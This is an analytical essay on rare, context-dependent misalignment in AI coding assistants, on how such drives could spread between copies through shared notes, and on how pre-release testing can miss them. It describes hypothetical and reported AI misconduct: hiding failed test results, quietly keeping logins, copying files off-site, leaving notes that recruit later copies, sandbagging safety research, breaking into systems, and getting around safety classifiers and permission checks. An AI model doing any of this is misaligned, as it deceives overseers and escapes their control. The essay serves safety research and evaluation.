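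Real incidents suggest that current models can start something harmful much more easily than they can keep it going. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases that approached the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, which is a copy of a model running without its developer's permission. The agents appear to be far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. Anthropic expects a persistent rogue deployment to require consistent effort, but warns that even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

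The break-ins during cybersecurity exercises probably came from a broad drive, not a rare one. But each involved a single copy, according to Anthropic, so they show that real damage doesn't require a plan shared by many copies. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

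### Repeated attempts and the chance of being caught

A drive that is active thousands of times a year will probably cause harm more than once, which gives people several chances to notice it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with the same independent probability. Even if that probability is the one most likely to produce exactly one attack, which is 1/n, the chance of exactly one is

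(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability that the model attacks exactly once is 44% with three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. In all these cases, the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

How much detection helps depends on whether people can undo the harm. If reviewers catch each test result the model hides with probability q, the expected number they miss before catching the first is (1 − q)/q. With q at 10%, they miss nine on average. For most sabotage of research, Anthropic thinks catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because staff would then look for similar cases and reverse the damage. They can't undo the publication of a secret or an injury to a patient. The calculation also fails if the first attack changes the model's later instructions so that the model doesn't attack again.

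Zvi doubts that developers would notice even repeated attempts. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the kinds developers already detect and tolerate. Reviewers could easily mistake a hidden test result for carelessness, and they would then fix it without looking for others.

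### Why coherent misalignment could be worse

In its April 2026 report, Anthropic gives four reasons to expect coherent misalignment to be more severe than misalignment confined to a few contexts. Some of them apply to the coding assistant much more than others.

A coherently misaligned model is misaligned on so many inputs that they probably include its best opportunities to cause harm. With the figures above, it would be misaligned at all 100 daily opportunities, while the project drive would be active at five and the lighthouse drive at almost none. But Anthropic notes that most of the harm from sabotaging research may come from a few high-stakes opportunities. If those are also the ones where the model has the most autonomy, the project drive could be active at most of them despite missing 95% of the total.

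Coherent misalignment also allows a model to cooperate with itself across contexts, by taking many small actions that add up or by preparing in one session for another. A rare drive usually doesn't allow this. With the lighthouse trigger, the drive has a one in a million chance of being active again in the next session. The project trigger is much more persistent, because tomorrow's session on the same project will probably have the same permissions and lack of supervision. If the drive has a 95% chance of being active in each later session, it has a 60% chance of being active in all of the next ten. The assistant could therefore carry out a long plan within one project, but it couldn't count on help from copies fixing bugs at other companies.

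A drive can also have effects after it becomes inactive. The man in shard theory's example, who wants to drink only on certain evenings, can order a case of whisky on one of them for delivery the following week. In the same way, the assistant could write a script that copies the project's files to another server every night, and the script would run regardless of what motivates the assistant the next day. It could also write in a note that a certain login is essential and nobody should remove it. Only the session that wrote the note would need the long-term goal. A later session without the project drive might protect the login in good faith, because following the project's instructions is part of its job.

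Anthropic accepts this exception to its argument. Context-dependent misalignment could work across contexts if the behaviour had significant control over what the model later reads, or if the same trigger were reliably present in many similar contexts. In one example, the company's researchers trained a test model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several contexts with the same external memory file. Their alignment audit, a planned search for unwanted goals or behaviour, missed the problem, although their routine monitoring could detect the bad behaviour when it occurred. The researchers chose this strategy for the model, so the exercise doesn't show that a model would develop it unprompted. But Lynch and colleagues saw frontier models sabotage code and mislabel material in simulations, and both actions can affect later work without the model doing anything more.

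Notes and scripts also have a disadvantage, since people and monitors can read them. To affect a later session, a rarely active drive has to leave something that others might find, whereas a plan that exists only in a coherently misaligned model's weights leaves no such trace.

A drive that was never active in training may also be much more obvious than coherent misalignment. Coherent misalignment would probably be active in training, where graders penalize bad behaviour they can see, so whatever survived would tend to be careful and covert. The inactive drive has had no such pressure, so the assistant might write in its reasoning that it is leaving out the failed test to save the project, and anyone reading that would know at once.

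This reassurance is weaker if the drive developed on a few large projects in training. Graders would have penalized the concealment they noticed and rewarded the concealment they missed, so training would have favoured subtler methods. METR argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts, though METR considered this unlikely. Leaving a sentence out of a report takes little planning, so the assistant could hide a bad result this way much more easily than it could hide a complicated theft.

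A model that is only rarely misaligned can help check other models, provided they don't fail together. If the assistant and a second copy reviewing its work each misbehave on one input in a million, independently, both misbehave on one in a trillion. At ten million interactions a day, that would happen about once every 270 years. But the two copies have the same drives, and the reviewer reads much of the same material. If the project's files and history also activated the reviewer's drive in half the cases where the assistant misbehaved, both would misbehave about five times a day.

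The project drive might not activate in a reviewer, since reading about an unattended project is different from running one. A developer could also use another model as the reviewer. Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview within the company. However, related training could have given both models similar drives. Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a monitor might be tempted to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. It saw nothing concerning, but said the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

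Despite these four reasons, Anthropic argues that rare drives are worse in one respect, because they are harder to find. A narrowly misaligned model may pass even adversarial, high-stakes tests because it really does behave well on nearly all of them. Suppose a coherently misaligned model would do 100 times as much harm as a rare drive, but auditors would catch it before release 99.9% of the time and the rare drive only 10%. If the two were equally likely to arise, the rare drive would cause nine times as much expected harm. These figures are invented, but they show that coherent misalignment isn't necessarily the greater risk just because it would do more harm.

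### Which readings of the exclusion survive

Whether the project drive disproves the claim that the assistant has no long-term goals depends on which of the four readings the developer meant. On the majority reading, the claim is still clearly true. That version of the claim is useful against harms that require constant misbehaviour, such as doing research badly across a whole company, but it provides almost no protection against leaks or hidden test results.

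The strict reading fails the first time the drive affects a decision. That failure is trivial if the drive only leads the assistant to write better documentation, but serious if it leads the assistant to hide dangerous results. Even then, the original argument against scheming still holds on the other 999,999 inputs in a million, where the assistant's good behaviour is sincere and tests of its other drives remain informative. But the developer can no longer extend that conclusion to large unattended projects, where it may be needed most.

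On the frequency reading, the assistant passes the 0.1% limit by a factor of a thousand, and a limit that excluded a dangerous drive would have to be extremely low. If every activation were an opportunity, the frequency would have to be under one in 3.65 billion to keep the expected number of activations below one a year. It would be more practical to apply the limit only to inputs that offer an opportunity. The project drive is active on five of the 100 such inputs that arise each day, or 5%, which would far exceed a 0.1% limit, while the lighthouse drive would still pass.

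The harm reading separates the two drives most clearly. Suppose a drive causes a $20 million loss on one in every 1,000 opportunities when it is active. The expected loss is then $100,000 a day for the project drive and $2 a day for the lighthouse drive, so only the project drive exceeds a limit of $10,000. A developer making this calculation has to estimate how often the trigger coincides with an opportunity, which is very difficult for a drive that nobody has found.

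## How a rare drive could become common

A drive can become active more often after release even if nobody retrains the model. The project drive depends on what the coding assistant reads, and other copies of the same model may have written much of that text. The drive could also become more common if the assistant reasoned about its conflicting drives and settled on that one for every situation. A claim that long-term drives affect behavior on under 0.1% of inputs could therefore be true at release but false a few months later.

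### Why a long-term goal would spread

Deployment-time spread happens when a motivation passes from one running copy of a model to others through what they read, write or remember. Copies share the same weights, but ordinary use doesn't change them, and one copy has no access to another's reasoning. A motivation can therefore pass between copies only through something like a shared codebase, a memory file or a public web page.

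Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that such spread is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently adversarial in the near future, though still unlikely with current models. In this argument, a model leaves training with largely benign motivations, but in some rare context one copy starts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. Its session will end long before it achieves the goal, so it would get further if other copies worked towards the goal too. It therefore has a reason to influence what they read, and any copy that adopts the goal has the same reason to pass it on.

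Most drives give the assistant no reason to spread them to other copies. If it is trying to get today's code through its tests, it gains nothing by making tomorrow's copies care about tests. When the project drive is active, however, it matters who works on the project next week, because a copy without the drive might give up the server login or report the failed test. The assistant could prevent that by leaving the copy a persuasive note. The same reasoning applies to almost any ambitious long-term goal, since more workers would help achieve it. Redwood Research therefore thinks that such goals are somewhat likely to win out over short-term ones, which give a model less reason to protect its influence or gain more.

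The first copy could acquire its long-term goal in several ways, including by covering up its own misbehavior. Current models seem especially prone to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed without cheating or lying. A copy that has hidden one problem may then have to hide the cover-up too, which gives it a growing stake in what later copies find out. It may not have to convert other copies to its goal to get their help. If they care only about reward, it could promise them reward in exchange.

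Mallen thinks this could happen in models that aren't capable enough to scheme in training. A model that schemes throughout training has to fool most of its audits, whereas one that acquires its goal in deployment has nothing to hide during an audit because the goal isn't active yet.

Whether the drive becomes common depends on R, the average number of later sessions in which one affected session activates the drive. If R is below 1, each chain dies out, and one original activation leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) affected sessions, counting itself. That average is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number of affected sessions grows by a factor of R each round. At R = 1.2, a drive that begins in ten of the assistant's ten million daily sessions would reach nearly all of them in about 76 rounds if nobody intervened and R stayed the same.

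Measuring only how often the drive is active at release gives no information about R. R also depends on the copies that do the reading. In the trading simulation described earlier, some models that had kept to their goal when working alone drifted from it when they read another model's transcript, but GPT-5.1 didn't.

### Cases of spread

Mallen's example of spread in a real deployment is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and often called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which had been in place for 16 hours and led it to echo users' extremist posts. Such a change explains much of the episode without any spread between copies, since every copy had received the same instructions.

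A later part of the episode is better evidence of spread. xAI reported that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. Text by and about earlier copies had changed how a different model described itself. But nothing suggests that any copy posted the name to influence others, or that the name came with plans for the future. The episode shows that public text can carry a character trait from one copy to another, which is only one step in Mallen's argument.

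A case in Anthropic's August 2026 report is closer to the full argument. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook, and an automated system scored the data they submitted. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, one agent worried in its reasoning that it was optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the work was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but still decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook.

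Other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until someone who thought progress was slow read the notebook. By then, several agents were partly refusing the work. Anthropic was troubled that a model had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at once, and that its reluctance had spread to other agents.

An unusual task prompted a new motivation in one agent, which recorded it in a shared notebook, and other agents acted on it. It isn't clear that the motivation was a long-term goal. The first agent may have cared about what the data would do after the experiment, or it may just have been reluctant to help anything evade a monitor. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the agent expected to happen to the data later and see whether its choice changed. The agent wrote down its decision openly, and there is no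 sign that it meant to recruit others. Because all the agents had similar training and the same task, some might have reached the same decision without reading the entry. Rerunning the experiment without that entry would help settle this.

Zvi questions whether Anthropic should have wanted full cooperation, since work on new ways to make models misaligned could easily be misused. On this view, the agents should have been free to refuse openly, and the fault lay mostly in Anthropic's process. That may be right, but a well-meant motivation can spread through a notebook just as a harmful one can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound into outcomes nobody wants.

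Short-term goals can spread too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Agents in separate runs used code repositories and public message boards to share ways of breaking into systems. Each agent could use what the others had found for its own test, so the behaviour could spread without any of them caring about the future. This weakens the idea that long-term goals have a special advantage in spreading, but it also shows that shared channels can connect agents in separate runs.

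### How far a motivation is likely to spread

One reply to Mallen is that selection is weaker during deployment than in training. Notes and memories go through far fewer rounds of selection than the weights did, and each note has to influence a model whose weights stay fixed. If intense selection in training has not made a model seek power, a few paragraphs of text are unlikely to do so.

Notes that help sooner also have an advantage. A note that explains a quick way to pass the tests is useful in the next session, so later copies have a reason to keep and repeat it. In a year, a note that helps the next day can go through 365 rounds of selection by results, while one whose benefits take six months can go through only two. Cheating and careless work should therefore spread through shared memory sooner than plans to gain power.

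However, the long-term goal in Mallen's argument can arise once, without gradual selection among notes, and the copy that has it then deliberately tries to preserve it. Deployment may also make the future more relevant to a model than training does. A simulated project in training usually disappears when the episode ends, but in deployment the code is still there the next day, and the assistant can expect other copies to continue the work. Thinking about what those copies will do is then an ordinary part of doing the job well.

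Experiments could help resolve this disagreement about how models behave. For now, the first reply seems stronger for notes in plain text, because researchers would probably struggle to write a note that made a current model scheme consistently. That could change if models store memories in a form people can't read, or keep learning from their work after release.

Current models are also poor at the planning and concealment that deliberate spread would require. Anthropic makes this argument, among others, about Claude Mythos Preview in the April 2026 report. Copies of the model communicate mostly through code, messages and other text that automated monitors or employees may read. Anthropic therefore expects that a copy would often have difficulty widely sharing a complicated plan or the unusual text that triggered its misalignment. Preserving either one through a single long session would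 often be hard too, since a model that fills its context window has to continue from a summary of its earlier work.

If such information spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic thinks at least one employee would probably come across it. The first attempt would also probably fail, because the misalignment either wouldn't spread far enough to do harm or would be easy to detect. Copies might use less closely monitored channels on the open internet, but Mythos Preview wasn't widely deployed, and anything that came back into the company would face the same monitoring as before. Models might also communicate in a code that people can't read. Anthropic considers this risk low because recent models often struggle to write ciphers that monitors can't easily decode.

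A motivation that spreads widely is hard to hide if each trace of it has an independent chance of being noticed. If each affected session leaves one note, and each note has only a 1% chance of being recognised as a problem, the chance that 500 notes all escape notice is about 0.7%. But if no monitor is looking for the kind of text the notes contain, extra notes do little to raise the chance of detection. In the notebook case, the text was legible and several agents had acted on it, yet it was discovered only because a person wondered why work was slow. Anthropic was right that someone would find it within days, but three days would be too long if the spreading motivation led to irreversible harm. Anthropic says that its argument applies mainly to attacks that take days or to damage people can repair.

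Mallen largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, but expects the argument for it to fail soon, as models get better at planning, hacking and avoiding notice. Mallen considers the fact that earlier models never tried to spread a motivation fairly weak evidence that a slightly more capable one won't, because greater capability is what would make such attempts worthwhile. Failed attempts may also be a poor early warning. A copy with a long-term goal can wait for a good opportunity, while one that cares only about its current task has to act now, so the attempts that developers catch may come mostly from the less dangerous kind of model.

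### The cost of conflicting drives

A long-term drive could also become common through the assistant's own reasoning. Suppose the assistant notices that it treats server logins one way during bug fixes and another way on large projects. It might decide that this makes no sense and choose a single objective to follow everywhere.

One reason to do so is that inconsistent preferences can waste computing time. Suppose that requesting a login and giving one up each take an hour of the assistant's allotted computing time. During a bug fix, its drive to follow the rules leads it to give up a login. On a large project the next day, its project drive leads it to get the login back. The assistant now has the same login and two fewer hours of computing time. After ten cycles it has lost 20 hours, which is a loss for every drive that the time would have served. Someone who profited from each request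 could keep the cycle going by alternating the two kinds of work.

The standard example of a money pump is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a penny for each swap to an option they prefer. After three swaps they have what they started with and are three pennies poorer. Proponents of coherence arguments conclude from such cases that a capable agent will tend towards preferences that nobody can exploit in this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of a single utility function. Two of the conditions concern gambles. The others are transitivity, which rules out cycles like the one above, and completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

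Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that an agent will have long-term goals. An agent can have coherent preferences about the next ten minutes and none about anything later. The assistant could stop wasting hours on logins by always giving them up, which would eliminate the project drive's influence as effectively as always keeping them would spread it. Rohin Shah made a related point in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the entire history of the world, so we can predict very little about what an agent will do from coherence alone.

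### Drives with vetoes

A group of drives may also be able to avoid exploitation without merging into one. John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* describes a system of several parts, each with its own consistent preferences. The system accepts a change only if at least one part gains and no part loses, so each part has a veto. In the assistant's case, the project drive would veto giving up a login the assistant already has, and the drive to follow the rules would veto acquiring a new one, so the assistant would keep the access it started with.

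This system has incomplete preferences. It doesn't prefer having the login to lacking it, or the reverse, but it isn't indifferent either. If it were indifferent, adding an hour of computing time to one option would make it prefer that option. The extra hour doesn't do so here, because one drive still favors the other option. The system accepts a swap only if at least one drive is better satisfied and none is worse satisfied, so no series of swaps can return it to where it started, minus a payment.

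In the 2023 essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Elliott Thornley argued more generally that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards. Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid them by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose the assistant has no preference between a login with ten hours of computing time and ten hours without a login. If it gives up the login and someone then offers it a login with nine hours, its preferences alone would permit the swap. But it has already turned down a login with ten hours, which is better, so under the rule it must refuse.

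Both defences are harder to apply to drives that depend on triggers. A veto works only if the drive is active when the choice arises. The project drive is inactive during a bug fix, so it couldn't stop the assistant from giving up a login that the assistant would spend an hour recovering the next day. Thornley's rule needs a record of what the assistant has turned down, which a new session may not have. A model whose drives come and go can therefore still waste resources in a way that Wentworth's system can't, though it may never detect the waste because no single session contains the whole cycle.

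Vetoes also have a cost, which Wentworth and David Lorell explored in a 2023 essay, *Why Not Subagents?* Suppose two proposals are equally likely to come up tomorrow. One would benefit the project drive by three points and cost the rule-following drive one, and the other would do the reverse. If each drive vetoes the proposal that harms it, nothing happens and both get zero. If the system commits in advance to accepting whichever proposal comes up, each drive gains an average of one point:

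½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

After enough agreements like this, the system acts as if it had a single complete ranking. This depends on whether the system can foresee such choices and bind itself to its agreements. The ranking is a compromise between the drives, and the long-term drive need not dominate it.

### A bargain that favours the long-term drive

A compromise can become more one-sided over time if only one of the drives concerns the future. Suppose the assistant works on the same large project every day and has ten hours of computing time to divide. A task drive favours using the time for the work the user assigned that day, while the project drive favours using it for whatever will help the project over the coming years. A standing plan in the project's memory file gives each drive five hours, and later sessions follow the plan. "Bargaining" here means only that the assistant changes the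 plan whenever both drives favour the change.

On the first day, the assistant considers moving one of the project drive's hours to that day's tasks and, in return, rewriting the plan so that the project drive gets one more hour on every later day. The task drive favours this because today's tasks get six hours instead of five, and it is indifferent to tomorrow. The project drive also favours it because it loses one hour today but gains an hour every day afterwards. The same deal is available the next day.

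| Day | Project drive's hours under the plan | Project drive's hours after the deal | Task drive's hours after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each deal gives the task drive an hour more than it would otherwise have had that day. But over the six days it gets only 20 hours instead of the 30 in the original plan, and from the sixth day on it gets none. The task drive gave away its future influence because it didn't value that influence, so no drive had to deceive or overpower another.

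The model of weighted drives gives a similar result without any bargaining. If an action affects only what happens next week, the task drive contributes nothing to its score, so even a weak project drive can determine whether the assistant takes it.

The example is fragile, though. If the task drive valued each day at more than half as much as the day before, it would oppose the first deal, because the lost hours would add up to more than the hour it gained. A drive to follow the rules could block any change to the standing plan. The user would also notice long before the sixth day that the assigned work wasn't getting done. A long-term drive would be more likely to gain influence over things that users seldom check, such as notes, permissions and the division of work among other agents.

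### Turning many values into one

In his 2023 essay *Value Systematization*, Richard Ngo describes a different way for drives to merge, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. A utilitarian, for example, regards honesty, generosity and keeping promises as good mainly because they tend to increase wellbeing, and then applies that standard to questions those values didn't cover. The simpler value is attractive in much the same way as a scientific law that explains many observations.

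On large projects, the assistant writes clear documentation, keeps backups and avoids quick fixes. While reflecting, it might systematize its drives by concluding that all these practices help a project succeed in the long run. It might then recognize that bug fixes also affect a project's future and begin to judge them by the same standard. A drive that was once active in one session out of 10,000 would then apply to nearly everything the assistant does.

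But the same habits would also fit under "do what the user would approve of", which is just as simple and at least as broad, and the assistant wouldn't necessarily choose the long-term version. People also often refuse to systematize. Many find utilitarianism appealing in general but reject it when it conflicts with a strong conviction about a particular case. An AI system might likewise put its particular drives first, especially if training had strengthened them over millions of attempts.

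Shard theorists and their critics disagree about how much of a system's original values would survive reflection. In 2022, Alex Turner proposed a way to train an AI to value diamonds, as a test case for instilling a chosen value. The AI would also acquire other values. Turner argued that a value with influence over the AI's plans would steer the AI towards plans that preserve that value, including when it decides how to change itself. Reflection would then work like a negotiated agreement in which the diamond value kept a share of the influence.

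Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* that the outcome depends heavily on how the system resolves its internal conflicts. Many human values are active only in certain situations. Someone who couldn't bring themselves to kill thousands of people face to face might still be able to drop a bomb on them. If they noticed this inconsistency, they could conclude that they should care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or that their reluctance to kill at close range was just squeamishness. Either conclusion would make their values more consistent, but the two lead to very different behaviour.

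If Turner is right, a drive that is active while the assistant reflects will probably keep some influence afterwards, so a rare long-term drive like the project drive is unlikely to disappear. If Soares is right, even an assistant with mostly good drives could settle on something its developers would dislike, and the result could depend on small details of the reflection. Neither view implies that a long-term drive will usually win. In the bargaining example, such a drive has some advantage because it is the one that favours gaining influence over later decisions, but only if it is active during the reflection.

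Where models reflect may therefore matter more than the general arguments about coherence. If they reflect mostly during long tasks, the assistant will tend to reflect during large unattended projects, when the project drive is active. Redwood Research adds that a copy running without permission would be especially likely to turn against its developers. It would already have acted against them once, and the obvious next step would be to keep them from finding out.

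If a model's weights are fixed, a conclusion that one copy reaches by reflection is lost when its session ends unless the copy leaves a record. A rare drive can then become common only if other copies read that record or reach the same conclusion whenever they reflect. There is no documented case of a deployed model settling on a single long-term objective in either of these ways.

### What a check before release would miss

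A developer that proved the strict version of the exclusion, that no input can activate a long-term drive, would not have to worry about spread or reflection as long as the weights stayed the same. A note from another copy is an input, and reflection is the network's response to an input, so the proof would cover both. If the strict version is false at release, spread and reflection affect how often such a drive is activated. If the model keeps learning during deployment, a proof about the original weights would not be enough.

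The frequency and harm versions have no such protection. A check before release estimates how often a long-term drive is active on inputs that resemble past use. Anthropic used data from real internal work in its assessment of Mythos Preview. It considers the main remaining risk of context-dependent misalignment to be a change in how its staff use the model, such as a new software setup that brings out previously unseen behaviour. Thousands of notes from other copies would be such a change, produced by the model itself.

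Mallen found that among several companies' recent reports on their models, only Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview discussed spread during deployment, and its overall risk assessment didn't return to the subject. Mallen recommends that such assessments cover how stable a model's motivations will be throughout deployment, instead of assuming they won't change. This recommendation is one argument for repeating the check during use.

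A developer could still test for spread in advance by planting notes from a copy with a long-term goal among the files that other copies read, then counting how many of those copies adopt the goal and write notes of their own. This would give an estimate of R. Redwood Research suggests a related exercise in which a team of testers controls a small, possibly random, fraction of a model's actions and tries to cause a safety failure somewhere else. The estimate of R would be most reliable for notes similar to those in the test. A memory file that thousands of sessions had edited over a year would be much harder to reproduce, because each entry would depend on the ones before it.

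To test the effects of reflection, a developer would have to let the model reason at length about conflicts between its drives in contexts where a rare drive might be active. The model might sincerely commit to short-term helpfulness in a session that began with a bug fix, but reach a different conclusion in one that began three weeks into an unattended project. If Soares is right about how sensitive the outcome is, even repeated runs from the same starting point could produce different results, and the developer would have to estimate how often each occurs.

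## Finding a rare drive by testing behaviour

To find the project drive by testing, an examiner has to activate it, which is hard when nobody knows its trigger, and then recognize it as long-term. Recognizing it is hard because an assistant that hides a failed test to protect a project next year may behave exactly like one that hides it to finish today's work. Most methods help with only one of these tasks. A large sample of ordinary sessions might include some in which the drive is active without anyone recognizing it, while a careful test of whether the assistant cares about next year won't detect the drive if it stays inactive throughout.

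### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper limit on the rate is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests would have been more than 95%.

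After 30,000 clean tests, the upper limit on how often the drive is active is one in 10,000 inputs. At ten million interactions a day, that still allows about 1,000 activations a day. If the drive is active on one input in a million, the chance that all 30,000 tests come back clean is (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

These figures assume that the examiner notices the drive whenever it is active. If an active drive leads to visible misbehaviour only one time in 50, then 30,000 clean tests give an upper limit of one in 10,000 for the misbehaviour, but the drive itself could be active on 0.5% of inputs, or 50,000 times a day. Running each test many times would help. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313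 harmful requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

Repeating the same scenarios can't replace testing a wider variety of them, though. If the 30,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios run 300 times each, and the trigger depends on the scenario, the developer has effectively tested for the drive only 100 times. The upper limit on the share of scenarios that activate it is then about 3%.

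### Tests from the wrong distribution

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour only for inputs like the ones tested. If all 30,000 tests are bug fixes, the project drive is inactive in every one, so even 30 million such tests would not reveal it. The results therefore put no bound on how often the assistant misbehaves on large unattended projects.

When the tests only partly match real use, we can calculate how much the upper limit weakens. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, the rate in real use is at most c times the rate in the tests, so the upper limit becomes 3c/n. For example, if large unattended projects make up 10% of a company's use but only 0.1% of the tests, c is 100, and 30,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 1%. If the tests include no such projects, c is infinite and the formula gives no upper limit.

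Researchers have made this mistake. An earlier team found no broad misalignment in models trained to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

Testing only inputs that give the assistant an opportunity to cause serious harm can reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier example, the assistant had 100 such opportunities a day, and the project drive was active in five of them. If a developer could draw tests only from inputs like those 100, they would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one in which the drive was active, compared with three million if they drew from all inputs. The developer wouldn't need to guess the trigger, because whether an input offers an opportunity depends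 on what the assistant can do there, such as which servers it controls. However, the tests would have to reproduce those inputs closely enough to activate the drive.

### Drawing tests from real use

One way to get a realistic distribution is to reuse real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

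1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind appears, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the existing tests. The median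 error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better than assuming no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Changes in users' requests mattered less.

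For the coding assistant, the method usefully preserves history. A new model can receive three weeks of accumulated project work in one input, so the trigger may be present from the start. But an older model did that work. If the drive activates only after the assistant itself has hidden a result, the older model's honest history may not activate it. The main study also left out business accounts, OpenAI's programming interface and its coding product Codex, the places where large unattended projects would be most common.

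OpenAI tested the method separately on 120,000 work sessions in which its employees used GPT-5.4 as an agent. Rerunning these with real tools could have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. A model used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones performed close to chance. If a behaviour had appeared in none of the 120,000 sessions, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of one in 40,000 on its rate in similar work.

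OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times in a day of ten million interactions, and the project drive in the earlier example is five times rarer. OpenAI still recommends adversarial testing for such cases.

### Searching for triggers

An examiner can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates this search with an auditor model. The auditor receives a short description of something to investigate, plays the part of the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Bloom, another tool from 2025, generates scenarios to measure how often and how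 severely a specified behaviour appears.

Anthropic now uses an automated audit of this kind when it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was quicker than Opus 5 to accept users' unverifiable claims that they had permission for something. Anthropic also monitored real work inside the company and caught the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

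An auditor can find a rare drive much faster if it can tell when it is getting closer. Suppose the project drive needs wide permissions, weeks of accumulated work and no human in the conversation, and each feature appears in one in 20 of the auditor's scenarios. If the features are independent and nothing unusual happens until all three are present, the auditor will need about 8,000 scenarios on average. If each feature makes the assistant slightly more protective of the project, the auditor can find them one at a time, in about 60 scenarios. An auditor that never simulates more than an hour of work will never find the drive, because the drive appears only after weeks of work.

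A successful search proves that the drive exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common the drive is, because the auditor deliberately chose unusual inputs. An unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper limit on how common the drive is, for the same reason that clean bug fixes don't.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine searching with an estimate of probability. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed rule, which gives every possible prompt a definite probability. It scores how severe the model's response to each prompt is, keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, and makes small random changes to them to find others at least as severe. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after five rounds 30 of 100 prompts produce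 the behaviour in question, the estimated probability is

0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.000003

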